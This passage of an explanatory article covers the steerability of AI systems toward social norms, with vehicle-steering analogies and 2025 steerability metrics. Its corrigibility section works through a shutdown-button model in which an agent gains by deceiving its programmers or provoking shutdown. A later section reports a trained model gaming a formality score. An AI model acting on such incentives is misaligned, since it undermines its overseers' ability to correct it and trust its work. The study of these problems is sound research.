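# Steerability of AI systems toward social norms, from training data to deployment

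## Steering, social norms and the stages of AI development

Steerability is how reliably a given person, using a given means, can move an AI system's behavior to a chosen target without unwanted changes elsewhere. The target may be as narrow as answering in French or as broad as following the manners of a whole community. The means, or steering input, is what the person changes, such as training data, feedback on sample answers, a written rule, a prompt, or the model's internal numerical states while it runs (activation steering). The unwanted changes are called side effects. For example, a chatbot trained to be polite may start agreeing with false statements. Researchers have also defined steerability with formulas, but the idea does not depend on them.

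Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on huge collections of text to predict which words come next. Developers train them further to act as assistants, which hold conversations, or agents, which carry out tasks.

The right answer to the same question can depend on the setting. Suppose an assistant can read a staff calendar in which Maria's entry says "surgery follow-up, back Thursday", and somebody asks why she is not there. If a patient asks on a hospital ward, the staff would expect the assistant to name the nurse covering for Maria and leave out the reason for her absence. In an office, the assistant should tell a colleague who needs Maria's signature that she returns on Thursday, but leave it to Maria to mention the surgery. In a family bakery where Maria is the owner's daughter and her aunt is asking, withholding the reason would be odd and a little alarming.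 Real hospitals, offices and families vary, so somebody would have to find out what each expects.

### Christiano's steering problem

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote an early statement of the difficulty, which he later published in shortened form as *The Steering Problem* (2018). He supposed that programmers already had black-box software with human-level abilities to predict, plan and learn. He then asked whether they could use it to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities.

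Christiano gives the example of a machine that has to run an academic conference. Its owners could try to write down what makes a conference good, but the requirements are too many and too varied. They could have the machine imitate successful organizers, but then it would never do better than the people it copied. Or they could tell it to maximize their satisfaction, but a thorough evaluation would greatly increase the cost, and a superficial one would produce a conference that does well on superficial measures.

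To define "useful", he imagined a person, Hugh, and projects that consult as many copies of Hugh as their resources allow. A program is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if people can efficiently convert every such project into one that uses the program instead, without much more time, computation or human labor and without significant additional side effects. He also considered a box that could run any algorithm in a single step, but he thought it was not clear how to solve the problem even with that box.

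The longer version considers the objection that real AI abilities, which are richer and messier than these idealized boxes, may be easier to put to use. Christiano replied that nobody could yet name an ability, short of exactly reproducing human behavior, that would make the problem easy. Language models have since strengthened the objection somewhat, because an owner can now describe a good conference in plain words and get a sensible plan. But Christiano also raised a problem with supervision that plain-language instructions do not solve. Human overseers cost far more than machines, slow down rapid decisions and may not follow complex reasoning. He pictured a million people overseeing a billion machines or more. For example, an assistant can answer questions about absences all day without anyone reading the answers first.

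### Capability, alignment and corrigibility

Capability is what a system can do. A model that can write both a discreet answer about Maria and a frank one has the capability that the ward and the bakery need. It must also be steerable for the hospital to get the discreet answer every time.

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) uses a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to please them. Other writers use "alignment" to mean a match between a system's behavior and human values. In either use, alignment describes where a system ends up, while steerability describes how well somebody can move it. A system can have one without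 the other. An assistant that stays discreet whatever its instructions may suit an office, but it can't adapt to a bakery where people expect more openness. An assistant that follows the latest instruction from anyone is easy to steer, but it will share private details, such as someone's surgery, with any caller who asks.

Corrigibility is about how a system responds to correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers when they alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

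Soares and colleagues doubted that an agent would accept correction by default, because an agent that maximizes some measure of value will usually score worse on that measure once somebody changes its goal. Their model has a shutdown button and a reward, *r*, that the agent collects for shutting down when the programmers press it. In an invented example, ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is one half. Deceiving the programmers cuts that chance to one tenth but reduces the value of the work to 9. Honesty is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *r*, and deception 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *r*, so deception is worth more whenever *r* is below 7.75. If *r* is too high, the agent gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button. In a case this simple, setting *r* to the most that the agent could get with the button unpressed removes both incentives,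 but Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their requirements.

A system can be fully corrigible and still hard to steer. Suppose the hospital where Maria works has its assistant retrained to keep medical reasons private. The assistant doesn't resist the retraining, but afterwards it also refuses to say who is covering her shift. Corrigibility also concerns only the programmers, while steerability depends on who is trying to steer. The assistant should be easy for the hospital to steer but hard for a stranger who phones claiming to be Maria's aunt.

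### What makes a rule a social norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms broadly, as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a narrower and more testable account in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, people follow a social norm because of what they expect of one another.

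Under Bicchieri's definition, a rule R is a social norm in a population P for a type of situation S if a sufficiently large part of P knows that R exists and applies in S, and prefers to follow it there on two conditions. Each person must believe that enough others follow R (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people will conform only if they also believe that the others may punish or reward them. In Maria's office, R might be "do not pass on a colleague's medical reasons". A clerk who keeps quiet because everyone does, and because everyone would think less of her if she talked, is following a norm. If she found that the whole floor gossiped freely and expected her to join in, she would no longer prefer to keep quiet.

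Such norms matter where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Suppose two colleagues each choose between keeping and spreading the other's secrets. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Bicchieri uses, each gets 3 if both are discreet and 1 if both gossip, while a lone gossip gets 4 and leaves the discreet one with 0. A narrowly self-interested person does better by gossiping, whatever the other does. A norm follower instead ranks mutual discretion first, mutual gossip second, and being the only discreet one last, and so does best by matching the other's choice. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, in which mutual discretion lasts only as long as the expectations behind the norm do.

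Bicchieri's account separates a norm from several things that people easily take for one:

- A law is an explicit rule that the state lays down, with formal sanctions. In many countries privacy law already restricts what an employer may disclose about Maria's health. That colleagues do not press for details is a norm, and gossip or a cold shoulder enforces it.
- A personal value does not depend on what others do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, offers the test of an excuse: "nobody else pays" is a reasonable defense for unpaid dues and no defense at all for murder. She also reports that people's own beliefs about what is right often fail to correlate with their behavior, while their beliefs about what their group approves correlate more dependably.
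- A user's preference is what one person wants from the system at that moment. The patient on the ward may badly want to know what is wrong with Maria.

Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from conventions, in which she includes etiquette and traffic rules, because following a convention normally requires no sacrifice. An automated car has to follow both kinds of rule, and the broad sense of "norm" covers both.

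The expectations that make up a social norm are people's, so steering a model toward the norm means getting it to behave in ways that meet those expectations. The model does not need expectations or preferences of its own. People's expectations are hard to infer from behavior alone. *The Rules We Live By* describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and put them in debt. They were responding to the norm of returning favors, but an observer would have seen no favors. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because following one means not doing something. Training text has some of the same weakness. If people in an office never discuss a colleague's surgery, there will be no emails about it, although novels, staff handbooks and advice columns provide part of the missing evidence.

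### From the choice of data to correction after release

A developer starts to shape a model's behavior by choosing which websites, books and code to train it on, what to filter out, and how much of each kind to include. The people who wrote the texts also steer the model, mostly without knowing it, and regulators do so through privacy and copyright law. If the data includes a lot of workplace advice but few conversations from family businesses, the model may become more familiar with the reserved manner of offices before anyone has written a rule about absences.

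Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, teaches the model to predict this text. The pretrained model can continue a scene on a hospital ward, in an office or at a kitchen table, roughly matching the manner of each, but it has no consistent way of answering a question about Maria. The developer may then add midtraining, which is further training on selected documents, such as hospital privacy handbooks or descriptions of how a careful assistant treats personal information.

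Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent using examples, feedback and rewards. Many developers work from a behavior specification, also called a constitution or model spec, which is a written statement of how the model should behave. The people who write it and those who rate sample answers strongly influence how the assistant behaves by default. For example, if they teach it to withhold health details about third parties, that default suits the ward and the office, but it also leads the assistant to lecture Maria's aunt about privacy.

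The business that deploys the assistant can change this with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation. The hospital instructs the assistant to say who is covering but never why, and the bakery tells it that everyone who asks is family. How closely the model follows such instructions depends largely on its earlier training, which the business did not control.

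Once a model is deployed, users steer it through the wording of their questions, the documents they supply and what they say about themselves. "I'm her aunt" is useful information in a bakery but may be a lie on a hospital ward, so a model that gives it the same weight in both places will go wrong in one of them.

Correction after release begins when somebody notices a problem. The hospital can rewrite its system prompt in minutes. The developer can retrain the model or withdraw it, which takes longer and affects every customer. Members of the public steer by complaining, talking to the press or no longer using the product. Regulators can intervene at any stage, usually by requiring developers and businesses to change a steering input rather than changing it themselves.

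Different parties have control and local knowledge along this sequence. The developer has the most powerful tools for steering the system but cannot know who will ask about Maria, while the hospital knows its ward but often has only a prompt to work with.

### Finding out a community's norms, and checking again

*Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE whose first edition appeared in 2019, recommends that designers first identify the norms of the specific community in which a system will work, particularly those for the system's tasks and roles. Designers should then implement those norms and evaluate whether the system conforms to them. The guide also recommends using scientific methods to identify the norms and continuing to do so throughout the system's life cycle. IEEE rejected a universal set of norms as unrealistic because communities "ranging from families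 to whole nations" differ, but it also advised against tailoring a system completely to individual wishes. For example, a care robot may check on a patient as often as that patient likes, but it should not adopt an owner's derogatory language about social groups. When a user's preference conflicts with the community's norms, the guide gives priority to the norms. Whose norms should count within a community, and how far, is also disputed.

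The guide also warns against simply copying the rules that people apply to one another. For instance, people may expect a robot to work without regular breaks but would not expect that of a human colleague. By the same reasoning, a family that likes to hear Maria's news from her mother may not want to hear it from a machine.

Much of this advice assumes a system built for a known setting, such as a medical robot or a self-driving car that follows one state's traffic laws. But the same general-purpose language model is used in hospital wards, offices and bakeries. The business that writes the system prompt is therefore largely responsible for identifying local norms, and it may lack the time and training for the empirical research that IEEE had in mind.

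The part about repetition carries over better. IEEE reasoned that any starting set of norms will be incomplete and that the community's norms will change. It therefore wanted systems, or their designers, to compare people's behavior with what the current rules predict, to ask for guidance when uncertainty passes a threshold, and to respond to instruction and complaints. It also wanted changes to be open to users and community representatives, because a system that learns new norms without review can learn bad ones. If the bakery hires staff from outside the family, for example, a question about Maria will need a different answer even though the model hasn't changed, and someone will have to notice that the prompt is out of date.

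## What the steering of ships, aircraft and cars shows

Vehicle engineers design and test steering separately from everything else a vehicle does. A shipowner can choose the engine and the destination without knowing how far the ship will travel before it turns away from a pier. In an AI system, capability corresponds to the engine, the steering target to the destination, and steerability to the ship's response when somebody turns the wheel. Engineers have long measured that response, and they learned partly from wrecks which features of it matter.

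### Stability and control in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines three properties of aircraft in its handbook for pilots. Stability is an aircraft's built-in tendency to correct for a disturbance, such as a gust, and return to its original flight path. Maneuverability is how easily a pilot can maneuver the aircraft and how well its structure withstands the stress. Controllability is the aircraft's ability to respond to the pilot's controls, regardless of its stability. Designers adjust these properties to the aircraft's job, so a training aircraft responds quickly to the controls, while a transport aircraft feels heavy and responds more slowly.

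The FAA also says that for an aircraft to be fully useful, a pilot should be able to control it safely up to its limits without unusual strength or exceptional skill. An AI assistant that stays discreet only when an expert writes its instructions would fail a similar test in a hospital where a ward manager writes them.

Static stability describes which way an aircraft first moves after a disturbance, and dynamic stability describes how its motion changes over time. An aircraft can start back toward level flight, overshoot, and swing farther each time. Similarly, a developer can retrain an assistant because it gossips, find it too secretive, retrain it again, and overcorrect more with every round.

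A vehicle that tends to keep its course is also harder to move off it. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* gives the example of a bicycle, which is unstable but easy enough for most children to ride. Training wheels make it stable but so clumsy that children soon discard them. The article also describes two camps of flight pioneers, which the historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called the chauffeurs and the airmen. The chauffeurs wanted a kind of winged automobile that would hold itself steady and need only steering. They had experimented mostly with unpiloted models, which cannot fly without built-in stability, and assumed a piloted machine would need just as much.

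Abzug and Larrabee describe in *Early Developments in Stability and Control* how Samuel Langley's airplane flew stably as an uncontrolled quarter-scale model but broke up in both of its full-size launches. They conclude that Langley and other rivals of the Wright brothers failed mainly because they underestimated the problem of control.

The Wrights put control first. They taught themselves to fly on three gliders, twisting the wings to roll the machine and moving a surface in front to pitch it up or down. The University of Liverpool explains that, during a roll, the wing with more lift also had more drag, which pulled the nose away from the intended turn. The brothers added a movable rudder to cancel this pull. The aeronautical engineer Fred Culick ranks control about all three axes as their greatest technical achievement.

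The Wright brothers apparently accepted the sideways instability of their machines on purpose, with the bicycle in mind, but Papachristodoulou and Culick report in *Flight Mechanics of the Wright Aircraft 1903-1912* that later studies leave no doubt that the pitch instability was unintended. Abzug and Larrabee cite a modern analysis in which the 1903 Flyer was so unstable that hardly anyone but the Wrights could have flown it. Over the next two years, the brothers made it more stable.

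Pilots and engineers needed decades to decide how much stability they wanted. After two years of flight tests, a research engineer and a test pilot at the US government's Langley Field laboratory wrote in 1921 that pilots generally could not tell a stable airplane from an unstable one. Thousands of people learned to fly in the unstable Curtiss Jenny. But Abzug and Larrabee report that the Sopwith Camel, a British fighter that was also unstable, killed many students because it stalled viciously.

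By 1935 flights were longer, landings were faster, flying in cloud was more common, and pilots had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio. Engineers had by then agreed that aircraft should be "stable, but not too stable", as two British researchers had earlier put it, with the right amount of stability depending on the aircraft's purpose. More recently, designers have made fighters unstable on purpose so that they respond faster, and computers move the control surfaces to keep them steady.

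How stable an AI system should be probably also depends on how closely someone monitors it. An unsupervised assistant on a hospital ward should follow its instructions even when a caller pressures it not to. A writing tool can be easier to steer because its user reads every line.

### How a ship responds to the rudder

Ships show most clearly how size and speed of response differ. In 1957 the Japanese engineer Kensaku Nomoto and his colleagues reduced the complicated equations of a turning ship to a model with two parameters. The textbook chapter *Nomoto Models* gives its simplest form:

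T × dr/dt + r = K × δ

Here r is the turn rate in degrees per second, dr/dt is how quickly that rate is changing, and δ is the rudder angle. K is the gain, which sets how fast the ship finally turns for each degree of rudder. T is the time constant, which sets how long the ship takes to build up that turn. If the helmsman puts the rudder over and holds it there, the turn rate after t seconds is

r = K × δ × (1 − e^(−t/T))

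A ship with K = 0.05 per second and T = 50 seconds, held at 10 degrees of rudder, has a final turn rate of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 degrees per second. It reaches 63% of that rate, or about 0.32 degrees per second, after 50 seconds and 86% after 100 seconds.

The heading lags further. After those first 50 seconds the ship has turned only about 9 degrees. If the helmsman then centers the rudder, the ship turns another 16 degrees before it settles. A helmsman who checks the compass too early will conclude that the rudder is having too little effect, turn it further, and end up far past the intended course. People who correct an AI system can make the same mistake, although the delay has a different cause. A developer may retrain a model, wait weeks for customers to receive it, and meanwhile keep getting complaints about the old behavior. If the developer takes these as evidence that the correction was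 too small, the next correction will be too large.

In this model, the conflict between stability and turning comes from yaw damping, the water's resistance to turning. K is the rudder's turning force divided by the yaw damping, and T is the ship's rotational inertia divided by the same damping. Halving the damping therefore doubles both K and T. The ship can eventually turn twice as fast, but it takes twice as long to build up the turn and to stop turning.

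*Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, describes the same trade-off. A very unstable ship turns well, while a heavily damped one is steadier but usually needs a wider circle to turn. Some ships hold a straight course only if the helmsman keeps working the rudder, and IMO accepts a limited amount of this instability because a good helmsman anticipates the swing. It accepts less at higher speeds because the ship travels more of its own lengths before a person can react. By the same reasoning, people can tolerate less instability in an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions before anyone reads its log.

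### Trials at sea

Designers of commercial ships used to pay little attention to how their ships handled. According to IMO, they relied on skilled crews to make up for poor handling, partly because they had no standard to design to, and some of the resulting ships caused accidents and pollution. In 2002, IMO adopted its *Standards for ship manoeuvrability* as resolution MSC.137(76). The standards apply to ships at least 100 meters long and to chemical tankers and gas carriers of any length. IMO invited governments to encourage their use on ships built from 2004 onward.

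| Trial | What the crew does | IMO's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turning circle | Holds the rudder at 35°, or at the largest angle allowed at that speed | 4.5 ship lengths forward by the time the heading has changed by 90°, and 5 lengths sideways by 180° |
| Initial turn | Applies 10° of rudder | 2.5 lengths traveled before the heading has changed by 10° |
| 10°/10° zigzag | Applies 10° of rudder, then reverses it each time the heading is 10° off the original course | First overshoot of 10° to 20° and second of 25° to 40°, depending on length and speed |
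| 20°/20° zigzag | Does the same with 20° | First overshoot of 25° |
| Stopping | Orders full astern at test speed | 15 lengths, or up to 20 for some very large ships |

Overshoot is how much farther the ship swings after the crew reverses the rudder. The limit depends on the time the ship takes to travel its own length, which is its length L divided by its speed V. When that time is between 10 and 30 seconds, the first overshoot in the 10°/10° zigzag may be at most 5 + ½(L/V) degrees.

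Suppose the ship from the earlier example is 200 meters long and moves at 8 meters per second, so that L/V is 25 seconds and the limit is 17.5 degrees. In Nomoto's model, ignoring the time the rudder takes to move, the ship's heading changes by 10 degrees after about 53 seconds and 2.1 ship lengths, and then overshoots by about 4 degrees. The ship passes both tests. A second ship with the same K but a T of 100 seconds would overshoot by only about 5 degrees, but it would fail the initial turning test because it would travel 2.8 lengths before its heading changed by 10 degrees. A buyer could not detect this difference from the final turn rate, which is the same for both ships.

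Crews carry out the trials in deep, open water, in calm weather, with the ship fully loaded, and IMO acknowledges that the results can't directly show how a ship will maneuver in other conditions, which are often the realistic ones. When a ship is tested without cargo, its stern often lies deeper than its bow, which is likely to make it much more stable than it would be on an even keel. A developer who tests an assistant only with short, polite questions has a similar gap in the evidence. IMO also wants ships verified again after any repair or alteration that may affect their handling, and AI developers could reasonably apply the same rule whenever they update a model.

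### Cars that run wide and cars that turn in

The same turn of a car's steering wheel can have different effects at different speeds. Tires produce sideways force only when they point at a slight angle to their direction of travel. If the front tires need a larger angle than the rear tires in a fast curve, the car turns less than the driver expects, which engineers call understeer. If the rear tires need the larger angle, the car turns more than expected, which is called oversteer.

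The standard formula for a steady turn gives the angle of the front wheels in degrees:

wheel angle = 57.3 × L/R + U × a

L is now the distance between the front and rear axles, and R is the radius of the curve, both in meters. The sideways acceleration a, in multiples of gravity, is V²/(9.81 × R), where V is the speed in meters per second. The understeer gradient U is positive for a car that understeers, negative for one that oversteers and zero for a neutral car.

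A car with 2.7 meters between its axles needs a wheel angle of about 1.5 degrees to follow a curve with a radius of 100 meters at walking pace, whatever the value of U. At 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour), it needs about 2.8 degrees if U = 3 and about 0.7 degrees if U = −2. If the driver keeps the walking-pace angle at this higher speed, the car with U = 3 follows a circle with a radius of about 179 meters and runs off the outside of the curve. The car with U = −2 turns into a circle with a radius of about 47 meters, unless its tires lose their grip first.

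The oversteering car also has a critical speed, here about 99 kilometers per hour. Above that speed, the driver would have to turn the wheels away from the curve to stay on it, and a small disturbance grows unless the driver keeps correcting. Manufacturers usually give ordinary cars some understeer because a driver who runs wide tends to turn the wheel farther, which is the right correction until the front tires lose their grip.

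For AI systems, this means it is risky to measure the effect of a steering input once and then rely on that measurement. An instruction that makes an assistant suitably discreet in a two-line exchange may be too weak in a long conversation with an insistent caller. A stronger instruction, tuned to that caller, may make the assistant useless to a patient who only wants to know which nurse is on duty.

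### What people have meant by steering AI

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the science of control and communication "cybernetics" in a 1948 book, after the Greek word for a steersman. He was interested in feedback, as when a steersman compares the ship's heading with the intended course and corrects for the difference. Machines can do this too, and ships' steering engines were among his early examples. Better feedback brings a ship more reliably to its set destination, even if that destination is the wrong one. In a 1960 article, Wiener warned that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

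The investor Jaan Tallinn compared advanced technology to a rocket, and the physicist Max Tegmark made the comparison well known in a 2018 talk about AI. A rocket needs power, steering and a destination, and they wanted people working on AI to think about all three. This is close to the division between engine, steering and port, but Tallinn and Tegmark had in mind a whole civilization's use of AI as well as single machines.

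In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about steering AI progress as a whole. He compared it to a bus that people cannot stop but can steer by choosing what to build first, what to use AI for and how to introduce it to society. AI progress could take a good course while individual systems remain hard to steer, or a disastrous one even if a company sells perfectly steerable assistants.

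The comparison that best fits a single AI system is a rider steering a horse. In a 2003 report for NASA, Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed that people should interact with an automated vehicle in this way. The rider can hold the reins tightly and direct every movement, or loosen them and leave the horse to find its way along a path. Either way, the horse sees obstacles for itself and may avoid them without being told. An AI agent, like the horse, has perception and habits of its own, though only in a limited sense.

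The essay *Steering systems* uses "steering" for what an AI does to the world, rather than what people do to an AI. A steering system in this sense has a set of possible actions and a description of an outcome, and it chooses actions that bring about that outcome. The essay separates how well such a system steers from what it steers toward. For example, the chess program Stockfish aims for checkmate at both level 1 and level 9 but is much better at reaching it at level 9. The main risk the essay describes is that somebody could join a few harmless components with a little code and get a system that steers better than any human, possibly toward a badly described outcome. Such a system could still be very hard for people to steer, so a claim that AI is getting better at steering is unclear unless the writer specifies who is steering what.

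### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

How far a car's front wheels turn depends on the steering wheel and the machinery, not on the driver's reasons for turning. A language model, by contrast, has to interpret its instructions. When a hospital tells its assistant to be discreet about staff, the assistant may interpret "discreet" more broadly than the hospital meant and withhold the name of the nurse who is covering a shift. A more emphatic instruction could make that kind of error worse.

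The contrast is a little less sharp in aviation. In an unstable fighter, there is also a computer between the pilot's hand and the control surfaces, and even simple linkages depend on convention. Abzug and Larrabee describe how the designer Igor Sikorsky crossed the rudder wires on his airplanes so that they steered like bicycles, and then had to warn conventionally trained pilots not to fly some of them. Sikorsky could still say exactly what each pedal did, while nobody can say exactly what every sentence a user might type will do to an AI model's behavior. A ship also handles the same whether or not anyone is conducting a trial, but a developer cannot safely assume this of a model trained on text about how people test AI systems.

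Steering a car does not change it, apart from wear, and prompting a model does not change its stored parameters. Training does change them, so the next steering input acts on an altered system, as if each turn of the rudder slightly reshaped a ship's hull. The values of K and T that an engineer measured before such a turn might no longer hold after it, which is a reason to repeat the trials after every round of training.

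A vehicle normally has one driver at a time. Even in training aircraft with two sets of controls, the instructor and student agree on who is flying. The hospital's assistant, however, takes directions from several parties in the same conversation. A car's lock also keeps strangers out of the driver's seat, but the assistant has no equivalent protection against a caller who falsely claims to be Maria's aunt.

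The deepest difference is that engineers know the directions in which a ship or an airplane can turn, while nobody has an agreed list of the directions in which an assistant's behavior can vary. A ship's heading is a single angle, and an airplane rotates about three axes. Steering an airplane also has side effects. According to the FAA, a change in airspeed also changes lift, drag and the force on the tail. But engineers can list these connections, measure them and design around them, as the Wrights did with their rudder. An assistant's discretion, warmth and honesty may be separate directions, or training on one may change the others. The hospital also has no equivalent of a compass to measure how far its assistant is from being discreet. Before anyone can set a limit like the IMO's five ship lengths, somebody has to decide which behaviors to measure and how far apart two of them are.

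## Mathematical definitions of steerability and their first tests

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several formulas for steerability. The formulas differ in what they measure: how well the result serves the user, how much a rewritten text differs from the requested one, or which results can be obtained by some request. Nearly all of the researchers' experiments test properties much simpler than a social norm.

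### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

A user who gets a poor result often cannot tell whether the model was unable to do better or whether a different prompt would have worked. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two cases with an equation. Let X be the set of all possible outputs and S the set that a particular model can produce. A reward function r scores each output by how well it serves one user's purpose, and h is the output that the user ends up with. Then

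max r over X − r(h) = (max r over X − max r over S) + (max r over S − r(h))

The left side is the user's total loss. The first bracket is the producibility gap, the part of the loss that no prompt could have avoided. The second is the steerability gap, the part that arises because the user did not get the best output the model could produce.

Suppose a ward manager wants a notice about Maria's absence. The ideal notice would score 10, the best one the model could write would score 9, and after several prompts the manager has one that scores 6. Her loss of 4 consists of a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 3. With a more capable model that could write the ideal notice, she might still end up with one that scores 6.

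A low steerability gap alone is easy to achieve. If a model can produce only one notice, every user gets the best notice it can produce, and the gap is zero. Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this effect by limiting an image model's random seeds, the numbers that set the starting noise for each picture. People then found it easier to get the picture they wanted, but the model matched pictures made by other models less closely.

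### Asking people to reproduce a model's own images

Measuring the steerability gap requires knowing what a user wants and what the best possible output would have been. Vafa and colleagues met both requirements by sampling an image from a model and asking a person to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model has already produced that image, the producibility gap is zero, and any difference between the goal and the person's result is due to the steerability gap.

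Participants tried to reproduce 554 goal images using 10 image models. Each participant saw a goal image, wrote a prompt, and revised it after seeing the result, for five attempts in all. Other people then rated how close the results were to the goal and found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. In 62% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

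The models caused some of the failure. In 54% of cases, raters thought a participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it.

Participants also learned less from their attempts than their best results suggest. Their best attempt scored 23% higher than their first on an automatic measure of similarity to the goal image. Vafa and colleagues then gave a language model each participant's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the goal image or any result. These variations achieved 52% of the human improvement when the model had as many rewrites as the participants, and 87% when it had 20. Much of the participants' improvement therefore probably came from having several tries rather than from steering.

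The task is stricter than most everyday uses. Participants had to match one particular picture, whereas someone who needs a picture of a dog for a poster will accept many different dogs. The 60% therefore does not estimate how often ordinary users are disappointed.

A smaller test with five language models was artificial in a different way. Participants tried to make a model rewrite a news headline into a particular target version, but they were not allowed to use words that appeared only in the target. A real user who knew the exact wording would have typed it. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time. All 15 models in the two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

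The most lasting result is that steerability depends on the controls as well as on the model behind them. Vafa and colleagues kept the same older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but let people choose between suggested variations of a picture instead of rewriting the prompt. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by rewarding good results, to decide how large the variations should be at each step. The final image was closer to the goal than the first in 55% of cases with text prompts and in 74% with the trained suggestions, which also more than doubled the average improvement. On abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words, the average improvement was about two and a half times as large.

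### Miscalibration and side effects

A single score for how well an output serves the user does not show how it went wrong. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, instead place every text at a point in a space of goals. Each dimension of the space is a measurable property on a scale from 0 to 1, such as reading difficulty or formality. A request to rewrite a text then has a starting point, a goal and a result, and three quantities describe the outcome:

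- The steering error is the straight-line distance from the result to the goal.
- Miscalibration is the part of that error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested change.
- The side-effect score, which they call orthogonality, is the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the length of the change that the model actually made.

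Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more or less formal. The text starts at (0.2, 0.5), where the first number is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The goal is (0.6, 0.5), and the model's version scores (0.5, 0.8). It is 0.1 short of the goal in difficulty and 0.3 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall divided by the requested change of 0.4, or 0.25. The model moved the text by √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

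The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, which is 45 degrees in this example. Miscalibration means that the text moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The miscalibration score is the same for too much change and too little.

### How well language models rewrote texts

Chang and colleagues used four properties of text that fixed formulas can measure: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Their difficulty scale runs from 0, a US school grade of 2.8, to 1, a grade of 12.9. They took 64 texts from news sites, social media, novels and television recaps, and wrote 32 requests for each. A typical request asked for changes in three properties, with "slightly" for a small change and "much" for a large one. They spread the goals evenly because collections of real chats contain many requests for longer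 and more formal text but few for shorter and more formal text.

The best single-attempt results were still far from the goals. GPT-4.1 had a median steering error of 0.429 and the open model Llama 3.3 70B had 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guesses. Larger models were better at judging the size of a change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion version. Side effects improved much less. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.718, which means it moved about 46 degrees away from the intended direction. Steps in random directions through four dimensions would have a median of about 0.91.

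When a request mentioned only reading difficulty, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make harder texts more formal as a side effect. It handled requests that fitted this tendency better (steering error 0.404) than requests that went against it, such as making a text harder to read but less formal (0.535). The experiment did not test whether discretion and warmth are linked in the same way.

Giving the small Llama model specific editing instructions, and no longer telling it to change nothing else, reduced its miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every style of prompt.

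Chang and colleagues also had the small model answer each request several times and kept the answer closest to the goal. With four tries, its median error fell to 0.404, lower than that of any larger model with a single try. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely did. Each further doubling of the tries lowered the error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a measure that identifies the best answer.

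Finally, they trained the small model with reinforcement learning on a simpler task that covered only reading difficulty and formality, with one change per request. The averages below come from 1,024 requests about texts not seen in training. They are not comparable with the medians above because the task was easier.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
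| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole error clearly worked, but it did not reduce side effects. The untrained model's side-effect score was low partly because the model copied the original text word for word in 13% of cases. A copy has no side effects, but it also does nothing the user asked for. The copying stopped after training.

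Chang and colleagues report that the trained model also treated the two properties more independently. Before training, its side-effect score was 0.216 for requests that fitted the usual pattern and 0.330 for requests that went against it. After training, the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. The difference almost vanished, but mostly because the score worsened for requests that fitted the pattern.

In one of their examples, a model satisfies a formula without quite doing what a person would want. The formality formula counts parts of speech, and adverbs and interjections lower the score. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model filled it with phrases such as "totally getting roasted". The formality score fell as requested, but the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, and the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. This is a small example of Christiano's worry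 about the conference that does well on superficial measures.

### Reachable and controllable sets

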